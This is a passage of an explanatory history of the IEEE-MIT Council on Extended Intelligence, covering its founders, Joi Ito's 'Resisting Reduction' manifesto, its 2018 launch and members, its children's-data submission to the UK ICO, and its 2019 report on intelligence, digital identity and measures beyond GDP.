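# The IEEE-MIT Council on Extended Intelligence: founders and work

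## The founders and the idea of extended intelligence, to 2017

The Council on Extended Intelligence (CXI) was an international group of academics, engineers, policy makers and business people that the IEEE Standards Association and the MIT Media Lab launched in June 2018. Its members held that machines are parts of human and natural systems, not rivals of people. They campaigned for participatory design (in which the people a technology affects help to shape it), personal control over data, and measures of progress beyond gross domestic product (GDP). In their launch announcement, IEEE and the Media Lab spoke of building "a new narrative" for autonomous and intelligent technologies. Much of that narrative already existed by the end of 2017, in an engineers' ethics programme and an essay by the Media Lab's director.

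### Two institutions and three founders

IEEE is a professional association of engineers that describes itself as the largest technical one in the world. Its standards arm, the IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA), brings companies and specialists together to agree on technical specifications. In 2016 IEEE counted more than 1,100 active standards and more than 500 in preparation. The most familiar is probably 802.11, better known as Wi-Fi. In Robohub's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016), a co-chair of one of IEEE's ethics committees mentioned this record in standards among his reasons for joining. Konstantinos Karachalios, who holds a doctorate in engineering and physics, was managing director of IEEE SA.

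The Media Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has research groups working on subjects as varied as brain implants, music and robots for children. Its director was Joi Ito, who had helped set up Japan's first commercial internet provider, headed the copyright-licensing organisation Creative Commons and invested early in Flickr and Twitter. Under him the lab had an online journal, the *Journal of Design and Science*, whose articles readers could annotate. MIT's *New Intersections for Design Science and Publishing* describes its outlook as "staunchly antidisciplinary". Ito later conceded that the lab had a "sometimes unfair" image as a "techno-Utopian hype machine".

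The third founder, John C. Havens, came from outside engineering and academia. According to his IEEE Standards Association profile, *John C. Havens*, he worked as a professional actor for more than 15 years, became an executive vice president for social media at the public relations firm Porter Novelli, and wrote several books, including *Heartificial Intelligence*. He was also the founding executive director of the IEEE programme from which the Council took much of its vocabulary.

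### The IEEE Global Initiative

That programme has had several names, the last of which is the IEEE Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems. Newman's *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2017) dates the first informal work to late 2015 and the public launch to April 2016. The programme aimed to get past both fear of the new machines and uncritical admiration for them. *Ethically Aligned Design*, a webinar notice from the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society, lists the programme's leaders in January 2017 as Raja Chatila, a French robotics researcher, as chair, Kay Firth-Butterfield as vice-chair and Havens as executive director.

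The Initiative's main product was a long document of ethical guidance for designers, *Ethically Aligned Design*. IEEE SA published the first version for public comment on 13 December 2016. More than 100 specialists wrote its eight sections, which covered subjects including law, personal data and autonomous weapons. It set out over eighty issues, with "candidate recommendations" for each, and drew more than two hundred pages of public comments. IEEE reported that by the second version the group had grown to more than 250 people, with new members from China, Japan, South Korea, India and Brazil, and the document to more than 120 issues. IEEE SA, the publisher, says the document informed the AI principles of the UN, the OECD and IBM.

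Members could also propose formal standards, and by the second version IEEE had approved eleven such projects, numbered P7000 to P7010. P7000 sets out a procedure for finding ethical problems while a system is being designed. P7006 concerns a software agent that would carry a person's own terms and conditions for the use of their data. P7010 concerns measures of wellbeing, so that designers could check whether a system benefits people using measures other than sales. Havens also promoted wellbeing measures in public. At an evening event he hosted, the OECD economist Fabrice Murtin said that GDP measures economic activity well but people's wellbeing poorly, in part because it hides inequality between households, according to IEEE's slides *Well-Being for Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2018).

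### Where the term came from

Ito (2015) reached a similar view in a different way in *Beyond "The Uncanny Valley"*, his answer to a question that the website Edge had asked many writers, "What do you think about machines that think?" He expected machines to be "exceedingly good" at work that involves speed, accuracy and large amounts of data. He rejected the belief that human beings are special. He wrote that people, trees, rivers and perhaps algorithms are all parts of one system too complex for anyone to grasp, and that it may never be clear who is in charge of it.

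The phrase "extended intelligence" appeared a year later, in a short essay that Ito wrote with help from Kevin Slavin and others at the Media Lab. *Extended Intelligence* begins with an old division in computer science. In 1963 John McCarthy founded a laboratory at Stanford to build a thinking machine, while Douglas Engelbart formed a group that wanted computers to strengthen the intelligence of small teams of people. Markoff, a journalist whom Ito quotes, calls this division artificial intelligence versus intelligence augmentation. Ito thinks both camps skip the prior question of where intelligence is located. He answers that it has always lain beyond any single mind, in networks of people and tools, so a new machine adds to an intelligence that already exists. He acknowledges a debt to "The Extended Mind", a 1998 philosophy paper.

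The essay thus makes a factual claim that the later manifesto mostly takes for granted. Its best evidence comes from "advanced chess", in which people and computers play as teams. Ito reports that such teams, sometimes including amateurs on laptops, beat both the strongest human players and the best programs. But the report he cites dates from 2007, and a team outplays its own program only as long as the human partner contributes something the program lacks. The example therefore proves that joint systems can be the strongest, but not that they will remain so.

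Ito first shortened "extended intelligence" to EI. WIRED's *A Plea for AI That Serves Humanity* gives "EI, or XI", and the Council settled on XI. The Council's formal 2019 definition differs from earlier ones and is based on awareness and shared values.

### The manifesto

Ito's "Resisting Reduction" (2017) grew out of an invitation from the literary agent John Brockman to read and discuss the mathematician Norbert Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings*. The group blog Boing Boing covered a draft on 31 October 2017 (*Resisting Reduction Manifesto*, 2017). The Media Lab dates the publication to 14 November, and Boing Boing (2017) announced version 1.0 on 20 December. Andre Uhl, who helped with research and editing, and the Buddhist monk Tenzin Priyadarshi, who taught a class on awareness with Ito, later joined the Council's leadership.

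Version 1.0, which Ito also posted on his own site as *Designing our Complex Future with Machines*, opens with biology. Cells exchange energy and matter through many different molecules, which scientists often call currencies. There is no master currency into which all the others convert. Each works only in certain processes, and the output of one process feeds the next. The result is a complex adaptive system, whose many interacting parts respond to feedback and so keep the whole within bounds, as a body holds its temperature. Human civilisation, by contrast, runs mainly on money and power, which people try to accumulate. Ito says that a company that pursues growth without regard to its surroundings behaves like a cancer.

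Here Ito cites Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in animals and machines. More than sixty years earlier, Wiener had warned against organisations that use people as "cogs and levers and rods", and thought it mattered little that these parts were flesh and blood. He counted corporations as machines, along with the metal machines of automation, and Ito adds the large technology companies as "machines of bits". On this view, people can lose control to a system with a single goal well before any computer thinks for itself. Ito suggests that the corporation, which outlives its members and is more than their sum, is arguably a superintelligence already.

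Ito mainly criticizes the idea of a technological singularity, in which AI improves exponentially, overtakes human beings and makes everything they have done insignificant. He calls this a religion. He says its followers have grown rich as computers solved one supposedly impossible problem after another, and have concluded that the whole world can be known and simulated. He objects that the start of an S-shaped curve looks much like an exponential one, and that growth in nature slows as systems adapt. Even pandemics eventually end. He also describes past attempts to apply simple theories to society. Schools built lessons around B. F. Skinner's principle of reinforcement, which works only for a narrow range of learning, and eugenicists took a crude view of genes, which the Nazis used.

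Ito bases his proposal on what he calls second-order cybernetics. In Wiener's day, an engineer could imagine standing outside a system and steering it. Ito argues that this approach does not work for climate change, poverty and chronic disease, because these problems often result from earlier solutions and because the person who intervenes is part of the system. He borrows Slavin's line that drivers are not stuck in traffic, they are traffic. He therefore rejects the "humans vs. machines" framing and proposes designing for the system that contains both, "not artificial intelligence, but extended intelligence". He calls the method "participant design", in which the people who take part in a system design it, and would judge results by "vigor and health rather than scale or power".

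Ito is vague about how to measure vigour. He mentions the ability to adapt creatively, resilience and the use of resources "in an interesting way", which a statistics office could not measure. To explain how change could happen, he relies on the systems theorist Donella Meadows, who held that changing a system's goals and paradigms does more than changing its rules. He therefore hopes that change will come through culture, above all through music and young people. IEEE is one of the few organisations he praises, for writing AI guidelines around human wellbeing instead of economic impact.

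### What the argument does to the forecasts

A reader could take all this as a demonstration that machines will not surpass people. It is not one. The S-curve point comes nearest, and a little algebra shows how far it goes. The standard S-curve is

f(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))),

where K is the ceiling, r the growth rate and t₀ the midpoint. Long before the midpoint the curve is almost exactly K·e^(r(t − t₀)), which is plain exponential growth. Early observations reveal r and the current level, but they cannot separate K from t₀: a low ceiling soon and a very high ceiling later fit the same data. Ito is right that an early exponential does not prove endless growth. Equally, the fact that growth must end somewhere is no reason to think it ends below the human level. A forecast that machines will outdo people needs only a K above that level, and no curve has to "go vertical", as Ito puts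 it. (An exponential never does.)

Ito's other factual premise is that the real world is irreducible, so no computer could capture it. He knew this was disputed, because he had recorded conversations with the computer designer Danny Hillis, who maintained that a computer could simulate the world, and with the Harvard researcher Martin Nowak, who disagreed. The manifesto contains no argument that would settle the dispute, but it matters little here, because people cannot simulate the world either and a machine could surpass them without doing so. Ito's remark that more computing makes us only "more computationally powerful", not more intelligent, would be more convincing if he had said what intelligence is.

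The manifesto is convincing when it challenges the hope that the singularity will turn out well. Ito writes that this hope requires believing that a sufficiently powerful system will somehow work out how to regulate itself, and he sees no ground for that belief. His objection does not depend on any limit to what machines can do, and if anything it grows more serious as they improve. The essay is therefore best read as an attack on the values behind the singularity and on the expectation that it will end well. It does little to weaken the prediction of superhuman machines, which is consistent with Ito's own expectations in 2015.

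Karachalios went further than Ito. In an interview with the podcast Voices in AI, he recommended "Resisting Reduction" and called the view of people as data-processing machines a "reductionist religion". He said that tools extend our intelligence but "can never be intelligent themselves", because they do not understand context. He saw the capacity to pose dilemmas as the mark of human intelligence. By dilemmas he meant problems with only bad outcomes for the person who raises them, such as speaking out against an injustice at the risk of one's life. This is more a definition than a prediction, and it rules out hardly any task that a machine might one day perform. It is also hard to reconcile with the 2016 essay, in which machines are full members of a distributed intelligence, but both views were present when the Council began.

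### The replies

Ito had planned the manifesto as the first stage of a publishing experiment, with replies to follow and then a book. The first round of replies, in MIT Media Lab's *JoDS Issue 3*, included essays by Stewart Brand, the legal scholar John Palfrey and the Media Lab's co-founder Nicholas Negroponte. Ito (2018) then announced a competition with prizes of $10,000 each for up to ten authors.

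One bookseller listed the book, Ito (2019), *Resisting Reduction*, for 23 September 2019, with the manifesto and nine responses, and another listed Ito (2020), *Resisting Reduction*, for February 2020. Ito resigned from the Media Lab on 7 September 2019, before either date. In 2021 MIT Press published Arista, Costanza-Chock and colleagues (2021), *Against Reduction*, with seven essays, ten authors on the title page and an introduction by Kate Darling. Ito's manifesto moved to the appendix. The earlier edition probably never appeared, although no cancellation announcement has been found. The later book omits three contributors on the 2019 list, Nicky Case, Kat Holmes and Molly McCue. It also doesn't mention the "Human+AI Centaur", a plea for mixed teams that the 2019 description had promised and that came closest to Ito's original idea.

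The remaining essays are mostly about who does the reducing and who is harmed by it. Costanza-Chock's *Design Justice, A.I., and Escape from the Matrix of Domination* begins at the airport, where body scanners use a male or a female template and flag transgender travellers as anomalies. Jason Edward Lewis, Noelani Arista, Archer Pechawis and Suzanne Kite draw on Indigenous thought to widen the "circle of relationships" to robots and other nonhumans. Cathryn Klusmeier traces the networks behind so-called noncommunicable diseases, and Vafa Ghazavi writes about justice and the moral imagination. These essays improve on the manifesto in one respect, since an airport scanner is a far more definite example of harmful reduction than the worship of growth.

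The replies in the book also soften the manifesto's argument. According to the publisher's description, Arista and colleagues accept that "we need not always resist reduction", because simplifying helps people make sense of complicated situations, and that the skill lies in knowing when to do it. Without that concession, the argument would be an objection to most of science and to IEEE's standards. Outside the book, the education writer Stephen Downes agreed with Ito's main point but preferred "networks" to "systems", because to him "systems" implies a built-in goal. None of these replies addresses whether machines will overtake people.

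### From essay to council

Ito and Havens met at an Aspen Institute roundtable on the future of AI. Ito (2018) describes the meeting in *Embracing a Future with Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* but does not date it. He had thought of IEEE as a place where engineers worked out technical standards, and he was surprised to hear its representative discuss ethics in a nuanced way. He writes that they had "soon" drafted the beginnings of the Council.

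Another part of the Council on Extended Intelligence's vision statement is based on Karachalios's submission to an OECD conference on AI policy, according to a footnote on the Council's website. The OECD, a Paris-based organisation of mostly wealthy countries, held the conference on 26 and 27 October 2017. Karachalios spoke in a session on transparency, oversight and ethics. The OECD's civil society advisory council, CSISAC (2017), counted his talk among the contributions from civil society, which was unusual for the head of a standards body.

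The founding meeting took place on 20 December 2017, the day Boing Boing announced version 1.0 of the manifesto. The council's February 2019 report, *The Case for Extended Intelligence*, describes the participants only as "a group of thinkers" and does not give their names or the location. It lists the three questions they considered: how human intelligence shows itself as computers keep getting faster and more powerful; what principles should guide the collection, processing and sharing of personal data; and how we should measure human progress.

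The group agreed on a mission statement and the basis of a vision in a few hours. The participants had earlier work to build on. IEEE already had standards projects on personal data and wellbeing, and the mission statement's first aim, "responsible participant design", was Ito's name for his method in the manifesto.

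## The launch, the members and the first projects, 2018

Six months after the December meeting, on Friday 22 June 2018, IEEE, its standards association (IEEE SA) and the Media Lab announced the Council in a joint press release. In it, Don Wright, then president of IEEE SA, complained that many technologists assume progress is always good and its results value-neutral, an assumption he thought often made technology "part of the problem rather than the solution". Ito wrote the same day that the Council's mandate was to make sure the new tools benefit people and the planet, make our systems more robust and do not reinforce existing biases. WIRED covered the launch in *A Plea for AI That Serves Humanity Instead of Replacing It*, which the Media Lab excerpted on its site. According to the article, the Council hoped to steer more of the talent and money going into AI towards projects that would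 improve everyone's lives, and its interests included helping people keep control of their identity as facial recognition spreads.

### The vision statement

The Council described its members as people who agreed with its vision statement, *A Vision for Responsible Participant Design*. Much of the statement, including the case for participatory design, had already appeared in Ito's manifesto. The founders also asked developers to address predictable risks at the design stage.

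They then name three areas that need urgent work. The first is a new narrative, built on the idea of extended intelligence. The second is digital identity. Companies and states gather all the data they can under outdated forms of consent, and the founders fear this could lead to authoritarian rule. The third is the measurement of success. GDP and similar figures favour short-term gains, so the founders expect progress in intelligent technologies to concentrate wealth and power in fewer hands.

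Midway through the statement, the founders write that stories about technology must get beyond an "us versus them" media mentality that pits humans against machines, because these technologies are far more mixed into everything else than the term "artificial intelligence" implies. A lending program, for example, works inside a bank, with the bank's data, staff and rules, so someone it turns down has a dispute with the bank rather than the software. On this reading, the story of humans against machines understates the responsibility of the machines' owners. The passages on surveillance and concentrated wealth support that reading, and they tell another "us versus them" story, between the public and the holders of data.

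The argument is much weaker against the fear that a machine might act against people on its own. A system can be thoroughly integrated into a hospital or an army and still pursue something nobody there wanted, and its integration would make it harder to switch off. The founders do not discuss this possibility, though they concede that the technology may increase our intelligence, or make certain groups more powerful, without making society more stable.

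### Leaders and members

Havens ran the Council as executive director. The Council's February 2019 report listed him in a leadership group of six, with Ito, Karachalios, Andre Uhl, Katryna Dow and Tenzin Priyadarshi. Priyadarshi directed the Media Lab's Ethics Initiative, and Uhl was a doctoral candidate at Harvard by the time of a later member list. Dow was the only one who ran a company. She had founded Meeco, whose tools let people store and share their personal data on their own terms, so she had both expertise and a commercial interest in one of the Council's main causes. The Council does not explain on its website how it chose its leaders or made decisions.

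About 50 people joined the council at its launch, and its website later listed 86 members. The longer list probably dates from after September 2019, because Ito appears on it without an affiliation.

The founding institutions supplied nearly a third of the names. The Media Lab appears in 15 of the 86 entries, including those of Rosalind Picard, who founded its research group on computers and emotion, and the designer Neri Oxman. Another 11 entries include a role at IEEE or in its ethics initiative, among them those of Karen Bartleson, IEEE's president in 2017, and Stephen Welby, its executive director. Ito brings the total to 27. Harvard was also well represented, especially by law professors such as Lawrence Lessig, Martha Minow and Jonathan Zittrain.

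The members from politics were Eva Kaili and Julia Reda of the European Parliament, the sociologist Anthony Giddens and the children's rights campaigner Beeban Kidron of the House of Lords, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister. The officials included Paul Nemitz of the European Commission, Anne Carblanc of the OECD and Amandeep Gill, who led the secretariat of a UN panel on digital cooperation. Vint Cerf of Google, one of the designers of the internet, and Paul Daugherty of the consultancy Accenture came from large companies. Marc Rosen, a Hollywood producer, was also a member.

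Several members were better known as critics. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate researcher at the Media Lab, had studied racial and gender bias in face-analysis software. Kade Crockford worked on technology issues for the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts, Ibram X. Kendi directed a centre for antiracist research, and the economist Kate Raworth had written against endless economic growth.

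The list of members is impressive, but odd for a body that wanted the people affected by a technology to help design it. Most of those people were not on the Council. No trade union or consumer association appears among the affiliations, and most members worked in the United States or Europe, with exceptions such as Edson Prestes in Brazil and Hruy Tsegaye in Ethiopia.

Membership seems to have been a light commitment for most. The Council set up three project teams, and seven people wrote the three chapters of its 2019 report. Others contributed short quotations. Lessig, Nemitz and the priest Eric Salobir appeared in videos for the website. According to a disclaimer in the report, members' quotations were personal views, not the positions of their organisations, so Cerf's membership did not commit Google to anything, and Nemitz's did not commit the Commission.

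The Council also scheduled an in-person plenary for members on 9 February 2019 in Dubai, at the site of the World Government Summit, an annual gathering of officials and executives. The programme covered AI and identity, according to *IEEE Council on Extended Intelligence, WPF Delegate* (2019), a notice from the World Privacy Forum, an outside research group that planned to send a delegate. The World Government Summit's *Council on Extended Intelligence and IEEE Plenary* describes the session with a passage from the vision statement.

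### The three projects

At the launch, the Council announced three projects and described what each would produce, but gave no deadlines. "Extended Intelligence – Awareness and Action" was to introduce organisations to extended intelligence and participatory design through articles, webinars and a curriculum.

A webinar followed within four weeks, on 17 July 2018. The advertised speakers were Ito, Karachalios, Uhl, Anja Kaspersen and Chelsea Barabas, a research scientist at the Media Lab. In its notice, *Reversing Reductionism with The Council on Extended Intelligence* (2018), IEEE said the public needed reassurance that people are biased and make mistakes but are not "inherently broken in need of fixing". It also rejected the idea that technology will inevitably devalue and replace human beings. This claim is stronger than any in the vision statement, and reassurance is a strange aim for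 a project on awareness unless the speakers had good grounds for it.

"Digital Identity – Democracy by Design" was to produce a data policy template for governments and organisations to adapt. The Council accepted that one policy would not suit every country and promised general best practices instead. It mentioned personal identity management systems and blockchain as possible tools. An identity management system lets a person keep facts about themselves in one place and decide who sees them. A blockchain is a shared record that nobody can alter unnoticed, which helps to prove what someone agreed to but is hard to reconcile with a right to have data deleted, so a useful template would have to specify which data belongs in each.

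The third project, "Enlightened Indicators – Measuring What's Good Versus Simply Growth", was to produce a wellbeing indicator template. The Council planned to base it on established measures, such as the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and the OECD's Better Life Index, which compares countries on subjects like housing, health and work-life balance.

The hardest question was how to weigh the many available indicators when they conflict, as when automation in a warehouse raises incomes but makes the work more stressful. Users of the Better Life Index decide for themselves how much each subject counts. A template that worked the same way would leave this question open, while fixed weights would have to be justified for every country that used the template. The Council did not indicate in its launch announcement which approach it intended.

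### The submission on children's data

The Council's first concrete intervention was a submission to the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator. The Data Protection Act 2018 required the Commissioner to write a code of practice for online services that children are likely to use, and the ICO had called for evidence. The Council excerpted its submission in its 2019 report.

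One excerpt is a request for the regulator to put societal measures of success ahead of technical or economic ones. Another describes data as a child's "legal proxy" in digital environments. The practical proposal was for every child to have their own privacy terms, written by the child or a parent or carer and readable by any computer. The terms would record the child's preferences and could attest to the child's stage of development.

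This reverses the usual arrangement, in which a company writes a long privacy policy and the user clicks to accept it. Suppose an eleven-year-old and her mother choose these terms: no advertising based on what she does online, no sharing of her location, and deletion of her data after thirty days. They add that she is between ten and twelve. Her tablet stores the terms as standard codes. When she opens a game's website, the browser sends the codes before the site collects anything, and the site's software compares them with what the site normally does. The software might switch off location and targeted advertising for her and confirm that it accepts the terms. Or it might reply that the site keeps data for a year, and the browser would warn her or close the page. She doesn't read a policy, and her browser sends the same terms to the next site she visits.

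That last feature is the proposal's main attraction. In its own response to the ICO, the 5Rights Foundation, a children's rights organisation chaired by Kidron, reported that children tire of ticking boxes on site after site and come to see consent as a chore. Terms written once would spare them most of that. But the Foundation also reported that 95% of users never change their privacy settings. Such users are unlikely to draft terms, and the children whose parents draft terms for them will tend to be those already well looked after.

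Another problem is that terms attesting to a child's stage of development would reveal to every website that the visitor is, say, seven years old, which is sensitive information. Also, in the UK a child under 13 cannot consent to the use of their data by an online service that relies on consent, so the child's terms could forbid uses of their data but could not validly permit them without a parent.

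The 5Rights Foundation took quite a different approach from the Council, although Kidron belonged to both and helped write the Council's 2019 report. The two approaches are compatible in theory, but they give the hard work to different people. The foundation's principles place responsibility for data protection on online services, "not the child", and it told the ICO that services needed no new technology, only different design norms and the will to adopt them.

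The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) chose to put the duties on the services. It consulted on a draft code in April 2019 and received 450 responses, according to Hunton's *ICO Publishes Final Version of Its Age Appropriate Design Code*. The code came into force on 2 September 2020, and services had a year to adapt. None of the fifteen standards in the ICO's *Age appropriate design* (2022) requires a service to read terms set by a child. The ICO describes the standards as technology-neutral principles that are "not intended as technical standards".

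The ICO's standards require services to set privacy high by default, and to keep location tracking and profiling off unless they have a compelling reason to do otherwise. Services must either establish users' ages with suitable certainty or apply the standards to everybody. They may not use design tricks to coax children into giving up data. The ICO relies on defaults because many children accept whatever settings they are given, a fact that also counts against the Council's proposal. A high default protects a child who has never thought about privacy. The regulator can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the underlying law.

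Two parts of the code partly resemble what the Council wanted. A service may ask an outside company to confirm a user's age range with a yes or no, which is similar to the attested stage of development. Services must also offer children tools to exercise their rights, for which the ICO suggests buttons such as "delete all my data". These still work separately for each service, on that service's terms. The code also makes the child's best interests a primary consideration, which fits the Council's request for societal measures, but that principle comes from the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which the Act already required the regulator to consider. So there is no good evidence that the submission changed the code. The code was still in use in August 2026, with new guidance after a 2025 change in the law, according to *Comply with the Children's code to protect children's privacy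 online* (2026).

Machine-readable terms did arrive by another route, and for adults as well, when IEEE (2026) published the standard IEEE 7012 on 20 January 2026. A person's software points to one or more ready-made agreements on a list kept by a neutral, non-business body, much as an artist picks a Creative Commons licence. The website's software accepts one, both sides sign electronically, and each keeps a matching record to produce in a dispute. The standard does not cover negotiating the wording.

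A short list of known agreements is more workable than terms that each child writes, because a website can prepare for a few agreements but not for millions of individual ones. However, the person must choose among preferences someone else has drafted. The standard also does not solve the problem of refusal, because there is no contract unless the website agrees.

IEEE had approved the project on 6 December 2017, two weeks before the Council's founding meeting, so the Council cannot have started it. IEEE's standards work may well have influenced the Council's submission, though no document connects them. Doc Searls, a writer who had long argued that customers should set terms for companies, chaired the working group. The standard is nicknamed MyTerms, and its backers hope it will replace cookie notices, according to InfoQ's *MyTerms* (2026). IEEE's *Individual Defined Privacy Terms Roadmap*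 describes a follow-up activity that IEEE has since begun on the grounds that websites routinely disregard the choices people make in those notices.

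## The 2019 report, The Case for Extended Intelligence

In February 2019 the Council on Extended Intelligence published the work of its three project teams as *The Case for Extended Intelligence*, its main publication. The Council issued it as a "request for input", so the text was a draft, which explains some of its gaps. Each chapter ends with survey questions for academics, engineers, policy makers and the general public, and the Council promised to publish the answers and a follow-up report later that year. The 5Rights Foundation passed the invitation to respond on to its readers.

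### Intelligence as awareness

Havens, Kidron and Uhl wrote the first chapter, which formally defines extended intelligence as "the awareness resulting from values-driven participant design". This design takes place "in and among systems of individuals, institutions, and technology" and prioritizes "human and environmental flourishing".

In 2016, Ito used "extended intelligence" differently, to make a claim about where intelligence is located. On its website, the Council on Extended Intelligence still offers the hypothesis that intelligence does not form in any single "collection of neurons or code". In that sense, a bank, with its staff, customers and lending software, has extended intelligence however it behaves. Under the 2019 definition, it has extended intelligence only if it has involved its borrowers in the design and put people's flourishing first.

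The change has a drawback. If flourishing is part of the definition, nobody can ask whether extended intelligence makes people flourish, because anything that failed to do so would not count as extended intelligence. The three authors also want design to reflect the values of everyone involved. But a borrower wants a cheap loan while the bank's shareholders want a return, and the chapter contains no procedure for deciding who gives way.

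Uhl explained the emphasis on awareness in a conversation with Audrey Tang later in 2019. He regarded extended intelligence as a spiritual idea at heart, in that the better people understand their part in complex systems, the better they can respond to problems such as climate change. Tang compared it with the more familiar ideas of augmented intelligence, which treats the computer as a pair of glasses or a bicycle for the mind, and assistive intelligence, which treats it as a servant. In Tang's view, extended intelligence goes further because it makes machines catalysts for change in people, in society and in their relationship with the planet. Tang would have put better measures of progress first, as the goal, with extended intelligence as the way to reach it and control over data as a support. The definition makes more sense on this reading, but it becomes mostly about people.

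### Capabilities and their limits

Havens, Kidron and Uhl prefer the word "capabilities" because they think "intelligence" leads people to imagine a mind inside the machine. They use "intelligent" only as a synonym for capable, and apply it to systems that use algorithms and data to address complex problems and may improve by evaluating their past decisions. They call a system "autonomous" in a given domain if it can still do its task when conditions there change.

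Like the vision statement, this vocabulary helps to assign responsibility. Sara Rendtorff-Smith, a Media Lab researcher, said that if AI is an extension of us, we should ask "an extension of whom?" But the vocabulary does no more than the vision statement to answer the fear of machines that act on their own. One survey question for the public is whether thinking of AI as a "capability" instead of a "killer robot" makes them less fearful, but changing the term doesn't change the machine.

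The members quoted in the chapter disagreed about this. Edson Prestes wanted to keep the word "intelligence" for humans, because machines do not understand the meaning of the steps they take. Craig Campbell, a city data official, preferred to talk about collaborating with machines and to skip the long discussion of how they might develop on their own. Hruy Tsegaye, the founder of iCog Labs, considered that discussion necessary. He thought artificial general intelligence, once someone built it, could have emotional as well as rational intelligence and might be conscious, and he asked whose values "this alien" would learn. Havens, Kidron and Uhl do not take up his question.

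Two members' claims about the limits of machines are now harder to defend. Sarah Spiekermann, a professor of information systems in Vienna, said the only true intelligence in AI is that "it can recognize patterns and details", and called this the most important difference from humans. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), a group of 10,000 AI agents directed by mathematicians at OpenAI solved one of these problems in September 2026. They proved that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can sometimes "blow up", and a computer checked the proof in the language Lean. Someone could still call this pattern recognition, but the phrase would then also cover what mathematicians do.

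Eva Kaili argued that AI cannot be fully intelligent because, "at the current and foreseeable technological level", it lacks emotional intelligence, so decisions that affect people will always need a human touch. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) reported that six language models averaged 81% on five standard tests of emotional intelligence, compared with a human average of 56% in the original validation studies. *HEART* (2026) compared replies by people and models to the same 300 emotional support conversations. Raters who did not know which was which preferred the model's reply in 46.8% of comparisons and the person's in 35.8%. People were still better at reframing a problem and at naming tension, particularly when the other person pushed back.

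Models are still weak at identifying hidden emotions. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5, and none identified more than 39% of hidden emotions correctly in English. Machines now have some emotional intelligence, but it is uneven. Kaili may have meant that machines feel nothing, which these tests cannot settle. A better reason to keep people in charge of such decisions is that someone must be accountable for them.

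### Digital twins

Dow, Kidron and Alpesh Shah, a strategy director at IEEE SA, wrote the second chapter. They begin with the records that people leave when they pay by card, order food or walk through a city. Together these records form a partial copy of the person, which the authors call a "digital twin". Whoever can "federate" the records, meaning bring them together in one view, can act on the twin. This is usually a company or a state. For example, an insurer could combine someone's grocery purchases with their pharmacy records and price a policy without meeting them.

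Elsewhere, the report uses the same term for a remedy. The introduction calls for twins that "mirror our individual and collective values", and one survey question describes a twin as something that gets a person's own terms honoured online, much like the terms in the Council's submission on children's data. The term therefore covers both the profile a company holds and the agent that would protect a person from the company. Legislators can open or restrict access to a profile, but an agent is useless until somebody builds it and companies agree to deal with it.

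The three authors then compare data to oil, infrastructure and air. If we treat data like oil, a handful of "barons" will hoard it. If we treat it like infrastructure, the public can manage it and share its value, as with roads and bridges. If it is like air, people's lives depend on having access to it. Oil is the poorest comparison, because burning oil uses it up, while any number of people can use the same record. Tang made a similar point about sending a picture over Skype, since the sender still has the picture afterward.

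Dow, Kidron and Shah conclude that the law should make data "a default public resource", with access guaranteed to all. In the next paragraph, they say each individual should be able to have data forgotten and to renegotiate the terms of its use. These cannot both be the default for the same data. A statute would have to draw a line between data that can be a public resource, such as bus timetables, and data that cannot, such as psychiatric notes. Dow, Kidron and Shah leave this to policy makers as a survey question.

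The report also divides the world into three approaches: Europe aims to empower the individual, Asia the state and the United States the corporation. This division is too crude to be much use. It groups Taiwan, whose privacy law Tang described as European, with China. India's own Supreme Court split four to one when it upheld Aadhaar, the national digital identity programme, in 2018. The authors admit that they had yet to see a significant improvement in citizens' digital rights in Europe. Paul Nemitz offered one reason. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) binds those who collect and process data, so a firm that only sells hardware or software is "completely off the hook", even if its product makes compliance difficult.

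### Ownership or autonomy

Alex Pentland, who directed the Media Lab's Human Dynamics group, argued for ownership rights in data. He said that people almost everywhere have rights over their bodies and belongings, and that they need the same rights over their digital identity so that they can "stand in the marketplace and negotiate". He meant rights that several parties can share, rather than exclusive ownership like that of a bicycle, because a purchase, for instance, concerns both the shopper and the shop. These rights would cover what happens to data and who gains from it. He also wanted inexpensive AI agents with a legal duty to represent people's interests.

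Kidron objected that calling data property means adopting the companies' language. She saw the issue as "a struggle for autonomy from commercially driven human outcomes". In her view, people need to control the purposes for which others exploit data more than the data itself.

Suppose a driver sells her location history to an insurer for a 10% discount. On Pentland's view, the market has worked, provided she understood the terms and can withdraw. But if most careful drivers do the same, the insurer can infer that drivers who refuse are careless and can raise their premiums, even though they signed nothing. Ownership rights don't help these drivers, because nobody took their data, but a ban on using location to price insurance would.

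Kidron therefore has the better argument wherever one person's sale of data affects other people, which is often, since companies use data about some people to make predictions about others. The rights Pentland favours would still help to enforce a ban, because individuals could see and challenge what happened to their records. Greg Adamson of the University of Melbourne went further than either, saying that nobody should request some kinds of data, such as "information which would enslave us", even from a willing person. The chapter, which Kidron co-wrote, is closer to Kidron's view because it prefers human rights to the distribution of assets as a way to correct imbalances of power. But it also includes a demand that individuals set the value of their data, which is a seller's right.

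### What GDP leaves out

Rendtorff-Smith and Vikash Mansinghka, who both worked in MIT's Probabilistic Computing Project, wrote the third chapter. They explain that GDP mainly measures market transactions. It leaves out unpaid care, environmental damage and the distribution of income, and it does not separate activity that improves welfare from activity that reduces it. Rebuilding after a flood, for example, raises GDP. They note that GDP grew early in the recovery from the 2008 financial crisis while most Americans saw no rise in their standard of living. Tsegaye said that Ethiopia's government had pointed to fast growth during twenty-eight years of tyranny, when "the people were not happy".

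Tang, who had joined this project team, was glad that it had moved away from simply opposing GDP, which Tang considered militant and impractical. The UN's Sustainable Development Goals contain 169 targets, and Tang thought GDP belonged among them as one target, useful for lifting people out of poverty but no more than that. This is a sensible position, and it fits the chapter, whose authors want to extend existing measures. They list six features of "enlightened" indicators:

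1. They take account of future generations.
2. They allow for differences in what cultures, communities and individuals value, and give people a say.
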